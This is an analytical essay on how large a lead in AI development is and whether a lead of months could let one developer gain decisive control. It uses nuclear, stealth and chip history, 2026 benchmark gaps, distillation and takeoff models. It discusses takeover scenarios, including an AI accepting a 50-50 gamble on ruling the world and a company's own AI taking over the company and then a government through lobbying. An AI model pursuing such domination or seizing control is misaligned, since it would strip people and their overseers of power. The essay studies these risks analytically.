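The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States didn't attack in the first two or three years, but it is less convincing for the years after the stockpile grew. By June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only ten months earlier, and could have struck America only by sending bombers without enough fuel to return or by smuggling a bomb into a harbour on a merchant ship. The United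 States still didn't attack. Even 300 bombs might have been too few to control a country that size, as opposed to destroying its cities, but by then moral limits and lack of intent probably mattered more.

The United States never tried to use its four-year nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, so the monopoly doesn't show that such a lead is too short. A less scrupulous or more risk-tolerant leader might have tried. Another member of the reading group argued that the United States would have refused a 50-50 gamble between ruling the world and being destroyed, but that an AI that cared only about the long-run result might accept it.

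### Sudden jumps in progress

A four-year lead was unusually valuable because the atomic bomb was such a large jump over earlier explosives. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for similar jumps in the history of technology. It defines a *discontinuity* as progress far above the previous trend, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, if a technology that had been improving by two units a year jumps from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

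AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which equalled at least 100 years. Many of these came from sparse or noisy data. Only ten events clearly jumped ahead of the previous trend by a century or more, including nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. These clear jumps appeared in 32 per cent of the trends, but AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general should be lower. It found no jump of ten years or more in the two AI trends it studied, chess ratings up to 2018 and image recognition in 2012, but both predate modern language models and are weak evidence about AI today.

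A short lead matters more when a technology improves in a sudden jump, as happened with explosives. Grace reports that the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT over roughly a thousand years. At that rate, a country with a four-year lead would have had explosives less than 1 per cent more powerful than its rival's. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, so the same four-year lead gave the United States explosives more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best conventional ones.

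However, a large jump doesn't necessarily produce a long lead. AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend, but the Soviet Union made the same jump four years later. The first intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, and the runner-up was at most 15 months behind. Grace explains that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the ocean unless it travels at about 7,000 knots. Rockets had been improving for years without affecting the record, because none could go far enough. When one could, it was far faster than any aircraft. A rival with its own rocket programme could make the same jump soon afterwards.

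If AI crosses a threshold like this, the leader could briefly be much more powerful than the runner-up, even if both had been progressing steadily. The advantage might also keep growing afterward. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, discontinuities often mark the start of faster progress, and a one-month lead would then mean a larger gap in capability.

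### Leads of a decade or more

One of the ten events was the launch of the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. By many measures, nobody built a larger one for about 40 years. But the ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, so other shipbuilders had little reason to match its size.

Kokotajlo wanted to exclude cases like this when he asked readers of the online forum LessWrong *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead on its nearest competitor?* He requested examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of competitors who wanted the same thing, preferably with a feedback loop like the one people expect in AI. He also hoped for solid statistics, but received only anecdotes. One person suggested Google's search engine, since its rival DuckDuckGo still had worse results after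 more than a decade of trying. Another suggested the research centre Xerox PARC, which invented much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s and early 1980s. PARC gave each researcher a computer when most businesses had none, but it lost this advantage once other companies mass-produced computers.

Others doubted that such leads mean much. One replied that it is often hard to tell a project that is far ahead from one that has gone off on a tangent, citing stealth aircraft and Moon landings. Intelligent, well-funded competitors may be waiting to see whether the technology is worth the cost. Kokotajlo later wrote that leads of up to three years are reasonably common, but said he had not investigated this in detail.

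Chip lithography is a clearer case, because the demand is enormous. The most advanced chips require machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. When chipmakers began mass production with this method in 2019, the Dutch company ASML was the only seller of the machines. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, had already given up on the technology. ASML and its suppliers had spent about two decades developing it, including a new light source and extremely precise mirrors. A newcomer would have to repeat much of this work before selling anything, in a market with only a handful of customers.

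Other countries also took a long time to copy stealth aircraft. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and China became the second country with an operational stealth aircraft only in 2017. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had a comparable ship in service within about three years. China has struggled for much longer to match American fighter jets, despite cyber-espionage. This conflicts with Bostrom's view that gaps between leaders and followers have narrowed over the centuries, as knowledge spreads faster.

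Their explanation is that any of a huge number of small problems can make an advanced aircraft fail, and a copied design doesn't reveal how the original engineers solved them. They write in War on the Rocks that even 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code would cause serious trouble, because a modern fighter's software runs to millions of lines. At that rate, five million lines would contain almost 30,000 defects. Engines are another obstacle. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

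This explanation applies better to AI chips than to AI models. A thief who copies a finished model also copies the solutions to all the small problems its developers faced. But to train the next model, a rival still needs advanced chips and people who know how to fix whatever goes wrong.

### Most technologies are not races

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) argues that a lead usually matters much less than people think. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, and Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars. But neither technology made one country dominant, and every developed country now has both. Alexander thinks AI will be similar if it is just another transformative technology. In that case, a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI, and could steal the technology and catch up.

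He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or doesn't. In his view, AI is more like the stealth bomber, unless it can improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues instead that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons.

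The main weakness of Alexander's argument is that he looks at who has a technology today, when a temporary lead may already have decided a war. In his own example of stealth bombers, America's enemies had no stealth aircraft at all for decades, rather than slightly less stealthy ones, and Iraq failed to shoot down a single F-117 in the 1991 Gulf War. CNAS (2019), a think tank in Washington, credits America's technical edge with giving it decisive superiority over regional adversaries for more than two decades after the Cold War.

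Alexander's claim about the first inventor is better supported. Benz built his car in Germany, yet in the Second World War the German army still relied heavily on horses, while the American army had trucks. Germany had less industry and was short of oil, so inventing the car first did it little good. Even America's long lead in stealth gave it no control over Russia or China, which both had nuclear weapons.

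## How close the leading AI developers are

Leads in AI are much shorter than leads were in stealth aircraft or chip lithography. On public tests in 2026, the best American companies are weeks to a few months apart, and the best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trail by a similar amount, mostly because the best of them are Chinese. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and they depend heavily on which test is used.

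### Measuring a lead

Measuring a lead in months requires a common scale for models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026.

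None of the earlier record-setting models had exactly Kimi K3's score, but scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the gap. The first measures from the release of the first model that scored higher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 4.4 months before Kimi K3. This understates the gap, because OpenAI had already passed Kimi K3's level by then. The second measures from the release of the last record-holder that scored lower, GPT-5.3 Codex, which gives 5.3 months and overstates the gap. The third, which scaling01 prefers, fits a smooth line through the record scores and gives about 5.1 months.

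Uncertainty about the score itself matters more. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, so the gap could be three to seven months on the same smooth line.

Estimates of the gap also depend on the choice of tests. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, several groups compared it with older American models. The shortest estimate of its lag comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of cybersecurity test, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

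| Test | Older model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI index | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

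AISI estimates that the simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The larger gap on this test suggests that GLM-5.2 falls further behind on long tasks than on short ones, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret than a gap in months. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. The same month, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another leading Chinese model, and found it about eight months behind. Both could be right, because if the top models already get nearly everything right on a test, another eight months of progress can add only a point or two.

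Percentage differences between scores on Epoch AI's index are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Kimi K3 scores 3 per cent below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has 162.5 points. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to one older model and 150 to another. If it had assigned them 30 and 50 instead, the same gap would be 8 per cent.

Tests of real work avoid some of these problems. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how well AI systems did on freelance projects, such as architecture and video editing. Human evaluators judged Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 per cent of the projects, compared with 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 is less than four points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, yet it matched or beat the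 professionals on two and a half times as many projects.

This still doesn't show how many months ahead Anthropic was, because a company can double its score on this test between releases only 12 days apart, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. People grade the test by hand, so the scores also depend on their judgement. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* accepts that tests of this kind are subjective but argues for more of them, since ordinary benchmarks all seem to hit the same bottlenecks.

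### The top American companies

The next table shows each developer's highest score in Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-August 2026. The last column gives the time since another developer first released a model with a higher score.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 | record |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 | record |
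| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, July | 157.3 | 4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | 157.1 | 5 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, August | 156.4 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August | 156.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August | 155.2 | 6 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level, because each score has an error range of about three points either way. The other American companies were no closer to them than the best Chinese companies were. So a company isn't near the front just because it is American, and a gap between countries is a gap between their best companies.

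The same data show how often the lead changes hands, a question raised about other software at AI Impacts' workshop on multipolar AI. OpenAI was usually ahead from September 2024 to June 2026, but seldom by much. Of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record in that period, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. The record passed from one company to another five times, and Google held it for only 16 days the first time and 23 days the second.

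The index from Artificial Analysis shows even faster changes. In June 2026, Fable 5 put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of any other company (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By mid-July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point and Kimi K3 within three. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, according to an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code. Fable 5 had scored 60 in June, but Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between, so the lower score doesn't mean Anthropic's models got worse.

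Models that tie on an index can also have different strengths. When Artificial Analysis tested how well models reason about long documents, GPT-6 Astra fully completed 33 per cent of the tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 26 per cent, so giving that test more weight would have broken the tie.

Google took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model open only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). It led for less than three weeks. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November, ranked third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Google had looked five months behind on Epoch AI's index as recently as August, but that figure came from its cheaper Flash line and was evidently a poor guide to what Google was about to release.

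Which of the top two models led in November 2026 depended on the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found the two models roughly tied on its index, but when its staff graded them on tasks from their own jobs, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz from November 2026 report results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70 per cent under standard conditions, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

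The lead can change often even when progress is steady. If two companies improve at the same rate but release models in alternate months, the lead changes every month because the latest release usually looks strongest.

### China and open-weight models

American models have set every record on Epoch AI's index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. Kimi K3 trails by about four to five months, which is close to the smallest gap in that period.

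The performance gap between Chinese and American models seems to have narrowed during the first half of 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, that the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily, a state newspaper, gave a figure of about 3 per cent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). None of these percentages measures how many months behind Chinese models are. Ahmed (2026) expects the trend to reverse, and warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips and an American crackdown on copying.

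Evaluators report different trends in how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks was six to ten months for most of 2025 but four to seven months in mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in general ability grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Epoch AI put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026.

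A jump by the closed models in the spring may explain part of the difference. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest gains in cyber ability since it began testing, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only the time open models took to match closed models from before that jump. Kimi K3 had not matched those gains when CAISI and AISI tested it in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models completed the hardest stage of an advanced cyber test in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI still ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. A model can therefore be four or five months behind on average and completely lack an important ability.

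In May, Epoch AI estimated the average gap between open and closed models at four months, or eight points. But at 14 points a year, the leaders need about seven months to gain eight points. The two figures probably differ because they measure different things. The four months is the time since a closed model reached the open model's score, while the eight points is the best closed model's current lead. If the leaders have just made a large gain, the gap in points grows immediately, but the gap in months does not.

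Open models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar benchmark scores. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the larger gap that AISI found on long tasks.

### Recent results as multiples

Some recent results by rival AI developers look like the famous cases of near-simultaneous invention, and they raise the same doubts about whether the rivals really achieved the same thing and whether they did so independently.

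At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, although the competition's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers and former medallists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed two days later.

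But the two-day gap shows only that each developer reached gold-medal level in time for the same exam, not that they reached it two days apart. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so a model that could have won gold in February and one that couldn't have until June would both have been tested in July.

The Navier–Stokes case is more like the dispute between Bell and Gray. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, written with a great deal of help from AI. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced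 Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes the second result.

The proofs came ten weeks apart but prove different theorems. The November result is stronger, since a fluid with no outside force is the case in which the force is zero. OpenAI had therefore not yet matched it by a strict standard, but it had by a looser one, since both groups had shown that the equations can break down.

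Their independence is also in dispute. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. The case is better evidence that two teams would have found such a proof anyway if OpenAI is right, whereas Buckmaster's account would show how quickly a well-equipped rival can exploit a hint. On either account, a strong competitor was within weeks of Anthropic's researcher.

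On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. It names no algorithms and withholds the methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies found the same weakness or different weaknesses in different algorithms.

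The joint announcement doesn't show how much time separated the two discoveries either. One company could have made its discovery months before the other, just as Darwin arrived at natural selection years before Wallace. Someone else could even have made the discovery earlier and kept it secret, as British government cryptographers did with public-key cryptography. Still, because the announcement uses the word "separately", this is probably a multiple in the loose sense that two developers independently gained a similar new ability.

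Reasoning models are probably a better guide to how long a developer can keep an important idea to itself. They raised the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index from 6 points a year to 14. OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 a little over four months later, and by late February 2025 Google and Anthropic had reasoning models too. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than OpenAI's first two reasoning models, but lower than the one OpenAI had released in December 2024.

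OpenAI's rivals had seen that the idea worked, so this was not fully independent invention, just as Galileo's telescope was not. But the case suggests that even a major idea may give its first user only a few months without competition.

### Why rivals stay close

Developers learn a lot from each other's published work. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights and a description of how it trained the model, which other companies could study. Published work should matter less as frontier developers disclose less about their best methods, although rivals can still see what is possible from the products on sale.

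People also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for first place. Others helped found Thinking Machines in early 2025, and within about a year and a half it had released a model nine months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index. It could hardly have come so close that quickly if it had needed to rediscover everything itself. Non-compete agreements might slow such moves, but California, where many of the companies are based, generally doesn't enforce them.

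The leading American companies also have similar inputs. They train on much of the same public text and code, and most buy chips from Nvidia, though Google designs its own. When better chips arrive, several companies get them at about the same time, so none gains much on the others. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence says they have responded with methods that need less computing power, which may reduce performance somewhat.

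The most disputed explanation for why the leading developers are so close is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer that is behind can send the stronger model many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. It doesn't have to discover how to get good answers itself, so it can save a lot of research and computing power. Developers also often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

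*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

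The public evidence doesn't settle how much distillation contributes. The Decoder suggests it may explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly on the most difficult cyber tasks. A follower can learn to imitate the answers it collects, but would have fewer examples of abilities that the leader restricts. The same pattern could also result from having too few chips to train for long, difficult tasks. Moonshot came closer to the leaders than Meta and xAI did in August, although both American companies can buy advanced chips freely. Either distillation or better engineering might explain this.

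Distillation alone probably can't put a follower ahead. If collecting a new model's answers takes one month and training on them takes two, the follower will be at least three months behind each release unless it adds something of its own. Distillation also depends on the leader continuing to sell access, because rivals can't distil a model that its developer keeps to itself.

If distillation explains most of China's progress, the closeness of Chinese developers to the leader only weakly supports the argument from near-simultaneous invention. They would be close because they had learned from the leader's product, as Hancock did from Goodyear's. The copying would still limit the leader's power for as long as it continued. A successful crackdown on distillation would help show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the gap should grow towards the nine months that Ahmed mentions, though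 tighter chip controls would also widen it.

### What public tests may hide

A developer can finish a model months before releasing it. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and its rival finishes an equally good one in April, but both wait until June to release them. Their release dates would show no gap, even though the first company had a three-month lead. A company that publishes everything immediately can also look ahead of a more cautious rival that is actually leading.

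In 2026, anyone comparing only public models would have missed at least two months of Anthropic's progress. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, but Artificial Analysis described Fable 5, released in June, as the first public model of that class. In mid-June, Fable 5 led one of Artificial Analysis's tests of office work while it was unavailable to customers. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw it.

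A developer that can run many more copies of its model also has an advantage over a rival whose model is equally good. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes proof. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of work for a single agent. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the computing power would have needed about 37 days. A benchmark that gives each model the same questions and the same budget would not show this difference.

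Differences in resources are largest between countries. According to The Next Web, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding and don't measure computing power directly. Chinese models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also got less far in the attack, which limits the benefit of its lower price.

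Finally, developers increasingly use AI to build better AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If a developer uses an unreleased model for this, rivals can't buy the same help, and the developer's lead could start to grow before any public test shows it.

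Unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses, which is some evidence that the hidden gap between the two companies is not very large. The evidence is weak because the dates and difficulty of the two discoveries remain secret. It also doesn't show how far Google or the Chinese developers might be behind.

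## When a lead of months becomes a decisive strategic advantage

A rival a few months behind may be nearly as powerful as the leader or far too weak to compete, depending on how fast AI is improving. Even a large advantage in AI lets the leader control other people only if it can use that advantage before the rival catches up or anyone stops it.

### What three months are worth

If capability grows at a steady percentage rate, a given lead always produces the same ratio between the leader's capability and the runner-up's. A three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

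The actual doubling time depends on what we measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. A developer with a three-month lead used to have AI that could complete tasks 1.3 times as long as its rival's AI could, and now the figure is 1.7. But AI that can handle tasks 1.7 times as long doesn't make its developer 1.7 times as powerful, so these ratios are only a rough guide to who would win a conflict.

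The ratio changes over time if growth accelerates. Suppose AI speeds up AI research so much that each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 weeks, the next takes six, then three, and all of them together take no more than 24 weeks. Capability therefore heads towards infinity at a definite date, T. At any earlier time t, a developer with a lead of L is ahead of its rival by a factor of

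1 + L/(T − t)

A developer with a 12-week lead is twice as capable as the runner-up when 12 weeks remain, four times as capable when four weeks remain, and 13 times as capable when one week remains.

No real system follows this curve to its end, because nothing becomes infinitely capable. Progress would slow at some point, perhaps because the developer ran out of better algorithms or needed more chips. If the leader's progress stopped with one week left on the curve, it would be at most 13 times as capable as the runner-up, and that advantage would shrink as the runner-up kept improving. After six weeks the leader would be seven times as capable, and after 12 weeks the two would be level. The leader would have less than three months to make its advantage permanent, for example by shutting down the runner-up's project.

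### Whether the runner-up speeds up too

Bostrom thinks that a project just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, because growth accelerates. But the formula assumes that the lead stays at 12 weeks. If whatever speeds up the leader also speeds up the runner-up, the lead might shrink to one week by the time one week remains, and the leader would still be only twice as capable.

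Bostrom uses *crossover* to mean the point at which an AI system starts to contribute most of its own improvement. In a comment on his chapter, Grace noted that before crossover most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the system. On this view, a leader can't pull far ahead before crossover.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He adopted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He gave Germany in 1939, for example, about a 90 per cent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent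 to a 30-year lead. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

The historical comparison is a guess, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. His main scenario, in which leaks and spying cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, also contains a mistake. He wrote that six months would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would be like five to 50 years, so it would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

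Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas, and its rival would need a year to find them. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the rival needs only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

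Kokotajlo compares two developers that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, the lead in time shrinks dramatically, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for domination if a project could keep it. He also thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

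The review may concede too much. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, two secretive developers could grow further apart in ideas while staying exactly three months apart in time, like the two cars. His correction is most reassuring if developers keep learning from each other and from public research, but frontier developers have been disclosing less about their best methods.

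### Whether a small group could outgrow the world

Christiano objects that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. In the guest post that Grace published, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everybody else. That gain would make the team's work worth about $10 trillion, which he described as a modest fraction of the world's output. A 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano also expects a small group to sell or lease its technology, because technology is more useful when more people use it.

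A developer with more money needs a smaller gain. A company that spends $100 billion a year would reach the same $10 trillion with a 100-fold gain. A gain that large is much easier to imagine if AI can do most research and one data centre can run millions of copies of it.

A member of Grace's reading group objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world, because it could instead defeat a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than other people create it. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of equipment and personnel. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with robbing everyone else.

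But Christiano agreed that a very fast increase in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For instance, if the ability to do AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely. He later told Kokotajlo that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

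Their remaining disagreement is mostly about companies. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, both made far more effective by AI, rather than by fighting it. He usually assumes that the company's own AI has already taken over the company. If such a takeover of the government is possible, a company with few resources of its own could gain those of a major power.

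### How much AI is speeding up AI research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines whether progress would accelerate if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms, but new improvements would also become harder to find. Progress would keep accelerating only if the first effect outweighed the second, which happens when doubling the research effort more than doubles the quality of the algorithms.

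To estimate the strength of this effect, Eth and Davidson compared how quickly algorithms had improved with how quickly the number of human researchers had grown. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be from five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given standard halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. The first estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after training, and the second includes savings from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months. They found that research effort had probably grown more slowly than algorithms had improved, so progress would accelerate in their model.

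A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run, and training each new model could take months. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could speed up both experiments and training, so these obstacles might slow the acceleration without preventing it.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate of the overall effect. He thought AI research by AI would most likely squeeze three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. In recent years, better algorithms have let the same chips run about three times as many AI systems each year. At that pace, a three-month lead would let the leader run 1.3 times as many AI systems per chip as the runner-up. If three years of this progress fitted into one, the yearly gain would be 27-fold, and the same lead would give a ratio of 2.3 (27^(1/4)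 ≈ 2.3). If ten years fitted into one, the ratio would be almost 16.

These calculations assume that the runner-up's research accelerates three months after the leader's. If both accelerated at the same time, the runner-up would cover the old three-month gap in one month, and the ratio would stay at 1.3.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by an economist at Epoch AI, gives a reason to expect less acceleration. Standard models assume that progress could be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. But a factory that makes robots couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hired, because they would have to try out some changes before designing others. AI researchers would also have to wait for the results of some experiments before starting others. And a million of them would be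 useful only if they could avoid duplicating each other's work and combine their results.

Trammell describes three possibilities, which depend on how quickly methods for dividing up and recombining work improve. If they improve as fast as the research effort grows, an explosion happens as the simpler models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, AI research by AI may only speed up progress to a new steady rate. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which is most likely.

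A limit of this kind would help the runner-up, because a leader with ten times as many AI researchers would gain little from the extra ones if it couldn't keep them usefully busy. But a good method for coordinating them could itself be a secret advantage. Trammell also notes that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start competitors the way human researchers do, which would remove one of the main ways rivals have caught up.

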